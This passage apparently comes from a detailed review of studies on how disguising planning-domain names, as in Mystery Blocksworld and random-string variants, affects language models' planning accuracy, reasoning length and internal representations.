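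The extra namings support this explanation only in part. Scores with "open" and "close" were as low as expected, but the cooking words also form a coherent story, and QwQ-32B did about as well with them as with invented words. "Open" and "close" are also odd examples of misleading names, because put-down does undo pick-up in Blocksworld, and "connect" and "disconnect" are reasonable names for stacking and unstacking. A model that guessed the rules from these words would often have guessed right, so it isn't clear why the score was only 5%.

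The naming that uses "release" for picking up and "grasp" for putting down gives clearer evidence of interference. Its predicates also contradict the rules, with a clear block called "occupied" and an empty hand called "crowded". QwQ-32B solved 7% of these problems, compared with 29% of those with invented words, so contradictory names hurt its performance more than meaningless ones.

Real words can also help. In the naming that scored 48%, a clear block is "unburdened", the empty hand is "hollow" and stacking is "entangle", all of which fit the rules fairly well. This may be why this naming scored 19 points higher than the invented words.

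These effects partly cancel out, so the 14 original namings made of real words averaged 25%, only four points below the invented words. Replacing plain names with invented ones lowered the score by 67 points. For QwQ-32B, most of the typical drop from renaming therefore comes from losing the helpful meanings, but interference lowers the score much further in some namings. This estimate depends on only one naming made of invented words, and those words may split into awkward tokens, which could account for some of the 67 points.

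### Misleading words against meaningless names

If interference is real, it should also appear in other models and other tasks. The study of 35 games, *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing*, compared dictionary words such as "chair" and "forest" with two kinds of meaningless name. Models had to work out the state of a game after five moves. These are the percentages of answers that were completely correct:

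| Model | Original names | Random strings | Placeholders (term1, term2) | Dictionary words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.4% | 64.3% | 58.3% | 52.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.1% | 41.1% | 42.7% | 31.3% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 38.9% | 7.9% | 8.3% | 1.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.3% | 5.9% | 1.0% | 0.1% |

All four models did worst with dictionary words. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 9 points when random strings replaced the original names and another 12 when dictionary words replaced the random strings, so interference from the words' usual meanings lowered its score slightly more than the loss of the original meanings did. GPT-OSS 120B lost 31 points with random strings, which left its score too low to fall much further. The study calls the overall fall mild, which is fair for Gemini 2.5 Pro but not for GPT-OSS 120B, whose score fell by at least three quarters under every disguise.

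*EvoPlan* (2026) made a similar comparison in Blocksworld. EvoPlan is a program in which a language model proposes a plan, a validator finds the mistake, and the model tries again. With GPT-OSS 120B, it solved every problem when the names were random strings but only 76.7% when they were deceptive. With Gemma 4 31B, it solved every problem in both versions.

With Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, the two scores were closer, at 78.7% for random strings and 74.0% for deceptive names. But the deceptive names took 3.7 times as many tokens, about 16,900 per problem compared with 4,600. *EvoPlan* reports that they made the model's reasoning much longer, and that the model needed a higher token limit for each answer to get past 70%. The gap between the scores would have been much wider if both versions had been given the same tight limit.

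GPT-4 had shown the opposite pattern in tests by Valmeekam and colleagues. When given one example, it did better with deceptive names than with random strings, perhaps because long strings are harder to copy and some of the deceptive words happen to fit the rules. Either kind of name can therefore produce the higher score, depending on whether misleading meanings or long strings cause more errors.

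A more direct test for interference is to redefine a single word and see whether the old meaning still affects the answer. *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (2026) does this with a method based on the Stroop test, in which people are slower to name the ink color when the word "red" appears in blue because they can't help reading the word. The study gave 11 open models temporary definitions of familiar words and measured how strongly the familiar meaning competed with the new one. Every model showed interference, and there was more of it where the model had a stronger initial preference for the familiar meaning.

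A model can choose the new meaning while still giving the old one some weight, and an ordinary accuracy score wouldn't detect such interference. But in a plan that depends on dozens of facts, even a slight pull toward the old meaning could cause an error at many points.

### Names chosen to make models fail

Obadinma and Zhu looked for the worst names they could find. They trained a small language model to propose names that made planning models fail, and compared its choices with random English words and with names from the same small model before training. They tested many different namings of each kind. These are the scores when a model answered in one attempt without an example:

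| Task and model | Plain | Random words | Deceptive names, untrained | Deceptive names, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, DeepSeek-R1 | 89% | 56% | 55% | 33% |
| Blocksworld, o4-mini | 92% | 44% | 72% | 40% |
| Unlocking a door, DeepSeek-R1 | 83% | 73% | 63% | 14% |
| Unlocking a door, o4-mini | 93% | 57% | 70% | 16% |

The task of unlocking a door needs little planning, since the model only has to fetch a key and use it. DeepSeek-R1 lost 10 points on this task with ordinary random words and 69 with the trained names. Researchers who used only random words would have concluded that DeepSeek-R1 handles the task well under a disguise.

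It is also hard to guess which names will mislead a model. OpenAI's o4-mini did much better with the untrained model's deceptive names than with words drawn at random. The trained names were harder for it than random words, even though Obadinma and Zhu had optimized them against a DeepSeek model. In Blocksworld, however, o4-mini scored only four points lower with the trained names than with random words, which could be chance.

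These are worst cases by design, so they don't show how a typical disguise affects the score. The trained names might also lower the score for some reason other than their wrong meanings. Obadinma and Zhu checked whether the text had become unusually long or unpredictable and found that neither was the main cause.

They then asked DeepSeek-R1 to work out what each strange name probably meant. It recovered most of the meanings, and did about as well on the sets of names that had made it fail as on those that hadn't. When they rewrote the problems with its own translations, it planned well again. It had slightly more trouble with the names in Blocksworld but still recovered most of their meanings.

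DeepSeek-R1 could therefore translate a problem and solve it in separate steps, but it apparently had trouble working out the meanings while planning. The same trouble may explain why a complete key helped GPT-4 so little, though GPT-4 was never tested on the two steps separately.

### How QwQ-32B's internal vectors change

Kharlapenko and colleagues also looked for signs of this process inside QwQ-32B. A language model passes each token through many layers. After each layer the token has a vector, a long list of numbers that encodes what the model has computed about it so far. The vector for "attack" depends on the text before it as well as on the word, so it can change as the model works out what "attack" means in the problem. To follow this change, they did the following:

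1. They chose a point in the model's written reasoning, such as the 7,000th token, and found every recent mention of an action such as "attack".
2. They averaged the vectors for these mentions, including the token just before each one, over many problems in the same naming.
3. They subtracted the average for all four actions, leaving only what distinguished "attack" from the other three.
4. They did the same for "illuminate", "plant" and the other replacements for pick-up, and averaged the results across namings.

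Let r(a, N) be the average vector for action a in naming N, and let m(N) be the mean of r(a, N) over the four actions. The vector from step 3 is c(a, N) = r(a, N) − m(N), and the cross-naming vector from step 4 is the mean of c(a, N) over all namings. Anything specific to the word "attack" or "plant" should mostly cancel out in this average, so what remains should reflect the action's role in the rules.

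They compared vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they point in opposite directions. As the reasoning went on, the vectors for words that named the same action became more similar across namings, leveling off at about 7,000 tokens. Around then, QwQ-32B usually stopped examining actions one at a time and began to combine them into plans. The vectors for different actions stayed less similar, although those for stack and unstack were closer to each other than to the rest.

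The vectors for the plain names changed in much the same way. They had almost no similarity to the cross-naming vectors early in the reasoning, but became more similar as it continued. QwQ-32B therefore seems to adapt its vectors to the problem even when the names are familiar words.

This adaptation doesn't come from reasoning training. Kharlapenko and colleagues gave QwQ-32B's written reasoning to its base model, the version before that training, and found nearly the same change, slightly slower. They suggest that reasoning models benefit because they write enough text for the adaptation to happen. But the adaptation isn't enough to solve the problems, since DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B solved only 8% of those with the standard disguise even though its vectors also converged.

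The vectors might also converge simply because "attack" and "illuminate" appear in similar sentences, with the same objects and the same kinds of preconditions around them. That could happen even if the model didn't use the similarity in its planning. To find out whether it did, Kharlapenko and colleagues had to change the vectors and see what happened to the score.

### Injecting the later vectors early

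They collected vectors from late in the reasoning on 40 problems that QwQ-32B had solved and injected them early in its reasoning on 100 other problems. Between tokens 1,500 and 2,500, they altered the vector at each mention of an action or predicate. The new vector was two thirds of the original, h, plus one third of the injected vector, v, rescaled to the original length:

```
h' = (2/3) h + (1/3) v
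new h = h' × (length of h / length of h')
```

QwQ-32B then continued from there. If the later vectors contained a better understanding of the rules, supplying them early should have raised its score. These are the average gains across the 14 namings, in percentage points:

| Layer | Vectors from the same naming | Cross-naming vectors |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.6 (p = 0.04) | 1.8 (p = 0.04) |
| 30 | 0.6 | 1.4 |
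| 40 | 0.6 | 1.4 (p = 0.02) |
| 50 | 0.4 | 0.9 |

The table gives p-values only where they are below 0.05. A p-value here is the chance of a gain at least as large as the one measured if the injection had no real effect. In a control that injected random vectors at layer 20, accuracy fell by 0.4 points.

A gain of 1.8 points means about two more solved problems in every hundred, while the gap between the plain score and the average disguised score was about 70 points. The paper also reports a rise from 33% to 43% for the standard naming, but this is the best result from four layers, and choosing the best layer after seeing the results exaggerates the effect. The average gains are also uncertain, because none of the eight comparisons in the table has a p-value below about 0.006, the threshold under a common correction for multiple tests. All eight gains are positive, which is encouraging,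 but they come from the same problems and so are not independent.

A stricter control shuffled the vectors, so that "attack", for example, received the vector for stacking. In the middle layers, from about 5 to 20, shuffling lowered accuracy, as expected if the vectors carry information about particular actions. From layer 30 onward, it raised accuracy about as much as the correct vectors did, so the gains in those layers can't depend on matching each action with its own vector. Kharlapenko and colleagues ran this control on fewer layers and namings than in the main experiment, and they don't explain the result.

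Two further experiments give some evidence that QwQ-32B uses these vectors. The first completely replaced the original vectors between tokens 2,000 and 4,000. The model did better when each action got its own cross-naming vector than when the vectors were shuffled. But it kept reasonable accuracy even when all the actions got the same vector, so it must have had another way to tell them apart. The second experiment subtracted the adapted vectors, which lowered the score by up to 2.9 points more than subtracting shuffled ones, with a standard error of about 1.1.

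Even random vectors improved accuracy at layer 10 and below, which is the result most relevant to interference. Random noise contains no information about blocks, so it can't have supplied a missing meaning, but it could have weakened a wrong one. Representations in early layers are closer to the word itself, so noise there may have weakened the association of "plant" with gardening before it could affect later layers. Shuffled vectors also helped at layer 5 and below, which fits this explanation.

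The injection experiments used only the 14 namings made of real words. Repeating them with the invented words would be a good check. Invented words have almost no ordinary meaning to blur, so noise should not help if this explanation is right.

Kharlapenko and colleagues acknowledge that they studied one reasoning model in one domain, used simple interventions and lacked the resources to try many settings. They expect similar results in other problems with a fixed set of actions, such as the Tower of Hanoi, but haven't tested this.

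### Renaming part of the vocabulary

*When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* measures the cost of missing meanings more directly, because its neutral symbols have hardly any misleading associations. Here are Qwen 2.5-72B's results on the same 40 Blocksworld problems at each level of renaming:

| Share of names replaced | Problems solved, out of 40 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 27 | 67.5% |
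| 25% | 25 | 62.5% |
| 50% | 19 | 47.5% |
| 75% | 15 | 37.5% |
| 100% | 16 | 40.0% |

The extra failures came from badly formed actions and actions whose preconditions weren't met. Neighboring levels of renaming differ by only one to six problems, so the exact shape of the decline is uncertain, though it looks gradual. Comparing no renaming with complete renaming is more informative.

The paper gives 95% confidence intervals of 52.0% to 79.9% for the plain score and 26.3% to 55.4% for the fully renamed one, and describes them as barely overlapping. Comparing these intervals ignores the fact that both scores come from the same problems. A paired test is better because it accounts for this by counting only the problems whose result changed. If renaming had no effect, those problems would be about as likely to go from solved to unsolved as the reverse.

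The totals of 27 and 16 show that 11 more problems changed from solved to unsolved than the other way, but they don't show how many changed altogether. This makes a considerable difference to the p-value:

| Solved only with plain names | Solved only with new names | p-value of the paired test |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0 | 0.001 |
| 16 | 5 | 0.03 |
| 19 | 8 | 0.05 |
| 24 | 13 | 0.10 |

The evidence for an effect would be very strong if renaming only made problems harder, but the drop could still be chance if results changed in both directions on most of the problems. The bottom row is the most extreme case the totals allow, but it is unlikely because an easy problem should usually stay easier than a hard one under any names. The effect is probably real, but settling the question would require the paired counts, which the paper does not include.

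Qwen2.5-14B, a smaller model in the same family, did much worse with neutral symbols, solving 16 of 40 plain problems but none of 40 renamed ones. The two sets contained different problems, but a difference in difficulty is unlikely to explain the fall to zero, especially since the larger model did no worse on the renamed set. Removing the helpful meanings of names can therefore be enough to reduce a model's score to zero, even when the new names aren't misleading.

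### Why this gap is smaller than those of 2023

Qwen 2.5-72B's score dropped by 27.5 points, to 59% of its plain score. GPT-4's drop in 2023 was not much larger, at 35 points, but it took GPT-4 from 210 solved problems to one, less than 1% of its plain score.

The problems were probably the main reason. They came from a collection in which half the solvable problems needed four actions or fewer and none needed more than ten, whereas PlanBench's problems need up to 16. In some, the initial state already met the goal. Short plans leave fewer chances for a mistake. If a four-action plan depends on 20 facts, a fall from 67.5% to 40% means accuracy on each fact fell from about 98% to 95.5%. With plans twice as long, the same accuracies would give scores of 46% and 16%, so the disguised score would be only about a third of the plain one.

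The prompt also helped, because it told Qwen 2.5-72B to think through the state changes, whereas GPT-4's prompt asked only for the actions. But the prompt can't be the whole explanation, because Kharlapenko and colleagues also let Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and Llama 3.3 70B reason step by step, and their scores fell from about 40% to nearly zero. Those two models were given four-block problems with the standard deceptive names. Qwen 2.5-72B was given problems, many of them shorter, with names that were easy to copy and had almost no misleading meanings. It is also larger than either model, so these results can't show how much each difference contributed.

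## How the gap has changed with reasoning models

GPT-4 solved 210 of PlanBench's 600 plain Blocksworld problems and one of the disguised ones. In September 2024, OpenAI's o1-preview solved 587 of the plain problems and 317 of the disguised ones. Whether the renaming gap has shrunk since 2023 depends on the measure. It grew from 35 to 45 percentage points, but the ratio of plain to disguised problems solved fell from 210 to about 1.9.

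### Points lost and share kept

Let P be a model's score on the plain version and D its score on the disguised version. The points lost are P − D, and the share kept is D / P. Kharlapenko and colleagues call the second measure "Accuracy Preserved". The table gives both measures for four models, all tested with deceptive names and no worked example. OpenAI's o1-mini is a smaller, cheaper relative of o1-preview.

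| Model | Plain | Disguised | Points lost | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 35.0% | 0.2% | 34.8 | 0.5% |
| o1-mini | 56.7% | 19.2% | 37.5 | 34% |
| o1-preview | 97.8% | 52.8% | 45.0 | 54% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 62.7% | 0.8% | 61.8 | 1.3% |

GPT-4 lost the fewest points but also kept the smallest share of its plain score, because it started with only 35 points and lost nearly all of them. The share kept is usually the better measure for comparing models whose plain scores differ a lot, because it adjusts for the starting score.

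The share of its plain score that a model keeps on disguised problems can also mislead. With one worked example, GPT-3 solved six plain problems and one with random strings, so it kept 17%, while GPT-4 solved 206 and 12, so it kept 6%. GPT-3's higher share depends on a single problem. Longer plans also reduce the share kept, so shares from different sets of problems aren't directly comparable. A model that scores near 100% on plain problems might also be able to solve much harder ones, in which case the gap on the easy problems understates the effect of the disguise.

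Neither measure shows whether the model solved the same problems in both versions. A model that solves 50 of 100 plain problems, and only the disguised versions of the other 50, loses no points and keeps 100% of its plain score.

### o1-preview and DeepSeek-R1 on PlanBench

Before o1, models had solved at most about a tenth of the deceptive problems in a single attempt. Even with fresh random strings, which it could not have seen in training, o1-preview solved 224 problems, or 37.3%. *LLMs and Planning*, the code repository for PlanBench, has a leaderboard that adds the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1:

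| Blocksworld names | o1-preview | o1-mini | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 97.8% | 56.6% | 99.1% |
| Deceptive | 52.8% | 19.1% | 43.3% |
| Randomized | 37.3% | 3.5% | 25.8% |

DeepSeek-R1 slightly beat o1-preview on the plain problems, but its score fell more under both disguises. It kept 44% of its plain score with deceptive names and 26% with random strings, while o1-preview kept 54% and 38%. On the 110 larger plain problems, DeepSeek-R1 solved 53.6% and o1-preview solved 23.6%. So a model can be better than another at long plans with familiar names and still be worse at short plans with strange ones.

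The leaderboard describes the random-string prompts as English. This matches the example in the o1 paper's appendix and suggests that the paper's main text, which mentions full PDDL descriptions, is wrong about the format.

A worked example helped most earlier models on the disguised problems, but it hurt o1-preview. Its score with deceptive names fell from 317 to 247 when Valmeekam and colleagues added one. A model that mainly copied the order of actions from the example should have scored higher with it.

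Plan length also affects o1-preview differently. GPT-4 was not clearly better at plain problems with short solutions than at those with longer ones, which Valmeekam and colleagues took as a sign of pattern matching. On the deceptive problems, o1-preview's accuracy fell quickly as the shortest possible plan got longer, and it used more hidden reasoning on problems that needed longer plans. We would expect both results from a solver that works through the steps and sometimes makes mistakes.

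Valmeekam and colleagues report that o1-preview solved 94% of the plain Logistics problems and 52% of the disguised ones. It therefore kept 55% of its accuracy, almost exactly the share it kept in Blocksworld with deceptive names. The Logistics result is useful because most of the evidence on renaming comes from Blocksworld.

### False claims that a problem is impossible

Earlier models generally gave a plan for every problem in this test, whether or not it could be solved. o1-preview sometimes answered that the goal was impossible, which was a new kind of failure when the problem was solvable. To find out how often these answers were right, Valmeekam and colleagues used the 600 solvable problems and the 100 they had made unsolvable.

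| o1-preview's answer | Plain names | Random strings |
|---|---|---|
| Unsolvable problem, correctly called impossible | 27% | 16% |
| Unsolvable problem, empty plan without explanation | 19% | 5% |
| Unsolvable problem, full plan that cannot work | 54% | 79% |
| Solvable problem, wrongly called impossible | 0% | 11.5% |

With plain names, o1-preview missed most of the unsolvable problems but was always right when it called one impossible. With random strings, it called 16% of the unsolvable problems and 11.5% of the solvable ones impossible. The test had only 100 unsolvable problems, so a difference this small could easily be chance. If half the problems in a set were unsolvable, o1-preview would be right only about 58% of the time when it called a disguised problem impossible, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

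The 11.5% amounts to 69 solvable problems and comes from prompts with a worked example. If the rate was similar without one, false claims of impossibility made up nearly a fifth of o1-preview's 376 failures with random strings. In those cases, it might have solved the problem if it had continued.

A solver could recognize these problems as unsolvable without ruling out every possible plan, the step that makes proving that no plan exists harder than finding one. The added fact contradicted the rest of the goal, as when c and d must each be on the other. Someone who pictures the blocks sees this immediately, but someone who has only strings has to work out from the rules that the two facts can't both be true. That may be why o1-preview noticed fewer of these contradictions in the disguised version.

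### Eight domains from the planning competition

The small PlanBench problems became less informative once models solved nearly all the plain ones. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, by Augusto Corrêa, André Pereira and Jendrik Seipp, uses much larger problems. The May 2026 version tests seven models on eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. The researchers generated 360 new tasks, 45 for each domain, so that no model could have seen them in training. The Blocksworld tasks have between 5 and 477 blocks, and some plans take more than a thousand steps.

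Every task also has a version that uses random strings as names. Each model got one attempt per task, in PDDL and without tools such as a code interpreter. VAL then checked its plan.

For comparison, they ran three classical planners with 30 minutes and 8 gigabytes of memory per task. LAMA is a common baseline, and DecStar and Scorpion Maidu each won a track of the 2023 competition. The disguise doesn't affect these planners, so each has a single score:

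| Domain | What the solver has to do | LAMA | DecStar | Scorpion Maidu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | Rebuild stacks of blocks | 28 | 26 | 29 |
| Childsnack | Make and serve sandwiches, allowing for allergies | 18 | 31 | 23 |
| Floortile | Paint a pattern on floor tiles with robots | 10 | 10 | 21 |
| Miconic | Take elevator passengers to their floors | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| Rovers | Collect samples and images and send data | 34 | 28 | 31 |
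| Sokoban | Push boxes onto goal squares | 21 | 17 | 22 |
| Spanner | Collect spanners and tighten nuts | 15 | 38 | 30 |
| Transport | Deliver packages by vehicle | 33 | 32 | 33 |
| Total out of 360 | | 204 | 227 | 234 |

The language models' totals and both measures of the gap are below. GPT-3.5 solved nothing in either version, so it has no gap to measure.

| Model | Plain | Disguised | Points lost | Share kept |
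|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | 3.9 | 94% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | 8.3 | 87% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | 14.7 | 74% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 | 5.3 | 88% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | 17.8 | 59% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | 5.6 | 0% |

Points lost and the share of the plain score kept again rank the models differently. GPT-4.1 lost fewer points than Gemini 3 Pro but kept none of its plain score. Corrêa and colleagues give the gap as a percentage of the plain score, so their 5.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro means that it kept 94.3% of that score, not that it lost 5.7 points.

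With plain names, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more tasks than any of the planners. When the names were disguised, it still beat LAMA and DecStar and came within three tasks of Scorpion Maidu. The comparison isn't equal, however, because the planners ran on a single processor core and might have solved more tasks with more time.

Newer models didn't always keep a larger share of their plain-task score on disguised tasks. Gemini 3 Pro solved 72 more plain tasks and 61 more disguised ones than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it kept almost the same share. From GPT-4 to Llama 3.1 405B, by contrast, plain scores rose while disguised scores stayed near zero.

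The Gemini models' small gaps could in principle come from the choice of tasks rather than the models. DeepSeek-R1's results on both tests allow a rough check. It kept 26% of its PlanBench score with random strings and 59% of its score across the eight domains, which suggests that disguise generally lowers scores less in the wider set of domains. In Blocksworld alone, though, DeepSeek-R1 fell from 19 solved tasks to 3, keeping 16%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 34 to 31 on the same tasks. The easier mix of domains can't explain that difference between the two models.

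### Domains where the disguise did no harm

The totals hide a good deal of variation between domains. In each pair below, the first number is the plain score and the second the disguised one, out of 45:

| Domain | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 34, 31 | 35, 39 | 28, 25 | 21, 12 | 19, 3 |
| Childsnack | 44, 40 | 41, 31 | 41, 29 | 38, 33 | 33, 28 |
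| Floortile | 25, 18 | 26, 13 | 4, 2 | 10, 3 | 5, 0 |
| Miconic | 36, 35 | 31, 23 | 20, 10 | 35, 28 | 27, 14 |
| Rovers | 16, 15 | 11, 13 | 6, 6 | 14, 10 | 9, 5 |
| Sokoban | 15, 14 | 14, 11 | 11, 6 | 15, 7 | 10, 0 |
| Spanner | 45, 44 | 45, 45 | 31, 41 | 45, 38 | 38, 34 |
| Transport | 30, 34 | 30, 28 | 20, 23 | 27, 21 | 16, 9 |

GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 scored lower on the disguised versions of all eight domains. Each Gemini model scored higher on the disguised version of at least one domain, and there were five such cases in total. A disguise removes information, so these higher scores may be due to chance. Each model had only one attempt per task and would probably not have solved exactly the same tasks on a second run.

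Four of the five cases are small enough to be due to chance. Gemini 3.1 Pro gained four tasks in Transport, and Gemini 3 Pro gained four in Blocksworld. A paired test gives a p-value of 0.125 for a gain of four even if the model lost no tasks, and the gains of two and three tasks are even weaker evidence.

Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 31 Spanner tasks with plain names and 41 with strange ones. This gain is harder to attribute to chance. The p-value is between 0.002 and 0.03, depending on how many tasks the model solved only with plain names. But the table contains 40 comparisons, so one p-value near 0.03 wouldn't be surprising even if the names had no effect. Running each task several times would show whether the gain is real. If it is, the strange names may have made the model reason for longer and check its plan more carefully.

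The same caution applies to Gemini 3.1 Pro's overall drop of 14 tasks. The domain scores imply that its result changed on at least 22 tasks, 18 for the worse and 4 for the better, which would give a p-value of 0.004. The p-value rises to about 0.04 if 40 tasks changed, and to about 0.09 if 60 did. Gemini 3.1 Pro therefore probably did slightly worse on the disguised tasks, but the totals alone can't confirm it.

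### The extra reasoning that disguised tasks take

A model can solve a disguised problem but take much longer than it would on the plain version. In tests by Valmeekam and colleagues, o1-preview averaged 40 seconds on plain Blocksworld problems, 83 seconds on versions with deceptive names and 111 seconds on versions with random strings. In Logistics, according to a later paper by the same group, the disguise raised the average from 84 seconds to 167.

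Corrêa and colleagues found the same pattern in Gemini 3.1 Pro, which used substantially more reasoning tokens on the disguised tasks. On some of them it reached its limit of 65,536 tokens, so it might have solved a few of the 14 lost tasks with a higher limit.

Some of this increase could occur because random strings take more tokens to write than common words. Researchers could separate this effect from any extra reasoning by counting the actions or states a model considers instead of its tokens.

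Reasoning models use more tokens even when the disguised names are ordinary words, so longer spelling can't explain that increase. Kharlapenko and colleagues found that PlanBench's deceptive names raised the average token count of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a smaller model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, from 2,387 to 8,500. The average rose from 2,674 to 10,636 for a similar model based on Llama, and more than quadrupled for QwQ-32B.

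Extra reasoning doesn't always help. The two smaller DeepSeek models wrote about four times as much on the disguised problems as on the plain ones, but their scores were only 10% and 15% as high. How much a model can write in one call seems to matter more for recovering the lost performance than how many tries it gets. *EvoPlan* reports that the limit on reasoning within each call held Qwen3-32B back on problems with deceptive names, while the number of revision rounds did not.

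A model that scores almost as well on the disguised version but reasons for longer is still affected by the names. The original argument assumed that a solver using only the stated rules would do equally well on both versions. Such a solver should also need the same number of steps on both, as a classical planner does. Gemini 3.1 Pro scores nearly as well on the disguised version but needs much more reasoning, at least if spelling out the disguised names accounts for only part of its extra tokens.

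The size of the gap also depends on how many tokens the model can use to reason, so a claim that a model has "no renaming gap" is incomplete without that limit.

The model might be using the extra tokens to look up the rules again before each action, keep a more careful record of the state, or translate the strings into a familiar story before it starts. People who solved the monster puzzles spent most of their extra time learning the rules. If models behave the same way, most of the extra tokens should come at the start, and their number should grow little with the length of the plan. If each step takes more tokens, the number should grow in proportion to the plan's length. Comparing reasoning length on short and long plans, in both versions, could distinguish these two possibilities.

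### The latest models tested

Misleading words often do more harm than random strings, and the eight-domain study used only random strings. La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, provide some results with deceptive names. Their main subject is a system that hands the search to a classical planner, but they also asked the models to plan alone. In the version of May 2026, these are the scores without the planner, averaged over three runs of 50 problems:

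| Problems | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Logistics, plain | 49.3% | 96.8% |
| Logistics, deceptive | 7.3% | 97.5% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 33.3% | 97.0% |

Gemini 3 Flash lost no accuracy when the Logistics domain was disguised, while GPT-5.4 fell 42 points to 15%. A setting such as the amount of reasoning GPT-5.4 was allowed is a more likely cause than a lack of ability, because it averaged 28% on the study's four PlanBench domains while GPT-5-mini, an older and smaller model, averaged 77%. GPT-5.4's low scores are therefore not good evidence that it was worse at abstract reasoning than o1-preview, which had solved 52.8% of the Mystery Blocksworld problems about eighteen months earlier.

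The grading is also weaker than in the other studies. La Malfa and colleagues had GPT-5-mini judge whether each plan corresponded to a reference plan, and they warn that such a judge may be unable to solve the problem itself. Its scores for the same GPT-5.4 answers varied across three gradings by up to 10 points on plain Logistics and 7 on the disguised version. These differences are too small to account for GPT-5.4's drop, but checking the plans with VAL would have shown definitively whether each was valid.

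GPT-5.4, from the first half of 2026, appears to be the latest model that researchers have tested on disguised domains without outside help. Gemma 4 31B, from the same period, solved every disguised problem in *EvoPlan*'s tests, but with help from a validator. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* appeared in October 2026 but tested an older model, Qwen 2.5-72B, which dates from 2024 and is not a reasoning model. No scores seem to be available for models released since the middle of 2026, so the best current models may well have smaller gaps than any in these tables.

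### Two readings of the results

In September 2024, Valmeekam and colleagues wrote that o1 seemed to be trained as an approximate reasoner, unlike earlier models, which they had called approximate retrievers. But they didn't think it had solved planning. Its scores fell when they changed the names or used problems that required longer plans, its plans weren't guaranteed to be correct, and it was far slower and more expensive than Fast Downward. In their October paper, they concluded that the improvements were neither general nor robust.

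After testing DeepSeek-R1, Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2025) still called accuracy alone "misleading and incomplete" in *A Systematic Evaluation of the Planning and Scheduling Abilities*, because reasoning models take a long time and their costs are large and hard to predict. They also found that other ways of spending the same computing budget could do just as well.

Corrêa and colleagues agree that meaningful names still help, since every model that solved any plain tasks solved fewer disguised ones. But they put more weight on how well the models still do on the disguised tasks. They argue that the strongest models can solve tasks that require reasoning without matching patterns in the meanings of words, and that the question of whether language models can plan "is settling". They also accept that language models need far more computing resources than planners. The planners typically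 solve a task within seconds on one processor core, whereas DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 gigabytes of graphics memory to run.

Much of the disagreement comes from the different models and problems the two groups tested. On PlanBench, a planner solves every problem, so o1-preview's failures look like a defect of language models. On the competition tasks, planners also fail, and the best one left 126 of 360 unsolved. A planner that fails returns no plan, while a language model may return a wrong one. Both groups recommend using a validator, which catches wrong plans.

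Cost and guarantees matter a great deal when choosing a planner, but they don't bear much on whether a model reasons from the rules, since a slow, expensive solver can still reason. The 2023 argument that a model's success depends mainly on the names relied on the model doing much worse on the disguised version. GPT-4 and o1-preview both did much worse, but Gemini 3.1 Pro does not when the names are random strings, so the argument can't show that its success depends mainly on the names. Its success could still depend on having seen similar problems, because it sometimes worked out which domain had been disguised.

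## Recognizing the original problem behind the disguise

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 231 of 360 disguised planning tasks, so it is tempting to conclude that it reasons abstractly from the rules. That reverses the argument of 2023, in which a low disguised score counted against abstract reasoning. The reverse argument is weaker because a model can solve a disguised problem in at least three ways:

- **Solving from the rules.** The model works out a plan from the stated preconditions and effects, without relying on any similar problem.
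- **Recalling a published disguise.** The training text included the new names, so the model already knows that "attack" stands for picking up a block.
- **Recognizing the structure.** The names are new, but the model notices that the rules match a domain it knows and uses the usual strategy for that domain.

Obadinma and Zhu print a solution in which DeepSeek-R1 appears to work from the rules. They use "fragilebottles" to mean that one block is on another and "glowingspork" to mean the action of stacking. DeepSeek-R1 listed what each action requires and changes, noticed that glowingspork creates the fragilebottles relation, and built a correct four-action plan around it. The printed reasoning never mentions blocks, although the middle is omitted.

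### Published disguises in the training data

The standard deceptive names have been online since February 2023, so o1-preview may have seen them in training. To check whether this mattered, Valmeekam and colleagues also tested it with new random strings as names. It solved 317 of the 600 problems with the published names and 224 with the new ones.

Recall therefore can't explain most of o1-preview's success. Even if the whole drop of 93 problems came from losing names it remembered, recall would account for 29% of the problems it solved with the published names. The true share could be smaller, since long strings are harder to copy and this may have caused some of the drop. It could also be larger, because several other models did better with random strings than with misleading words, and if o1-preview has the same advantage, it would offset part of the loss.

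Having the names online doesn't seem to help models much by itself. Llama 3.1 405B came out in July 2024, more than a year after the names appeared, and solved five of the disguised problems without an example. QwQ-32B scored 33% with the published deceptive names but did better with some of the sets of names newly invented by Kharlapenko and colleagues.

When the names were random strings, QwQ-32B explicitly identified the problem as Blocksworld and translated the strings into ordinary actions. Its reasoning took about 2,000 tokens, compared with an average of 3,633 on the plain problems and typically 15,000 to 20,000 for its successful solutions under other namings. Kharlapenko and colleagues conclude that some version of Mystery Blocksworld was probably in the model's training data. They saw no such recognition under the other namings.

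If QwQ-32B had memorized particular names, they would most likely be the standard deceptive ones, which other papers copy most often. Its training data may instead have mentioned that researchers disguise Blocksworld with random strings. The model could then guess that a prompt full of random strings was Blocksworld, whatever the strings were. The guess would have been even easier if the random-string prompt kept the labels "Block A" and "Block B", which appear in the printed deceptive prompt. Misleading words might prevent the guess by suggesting another subject, such as gardening.

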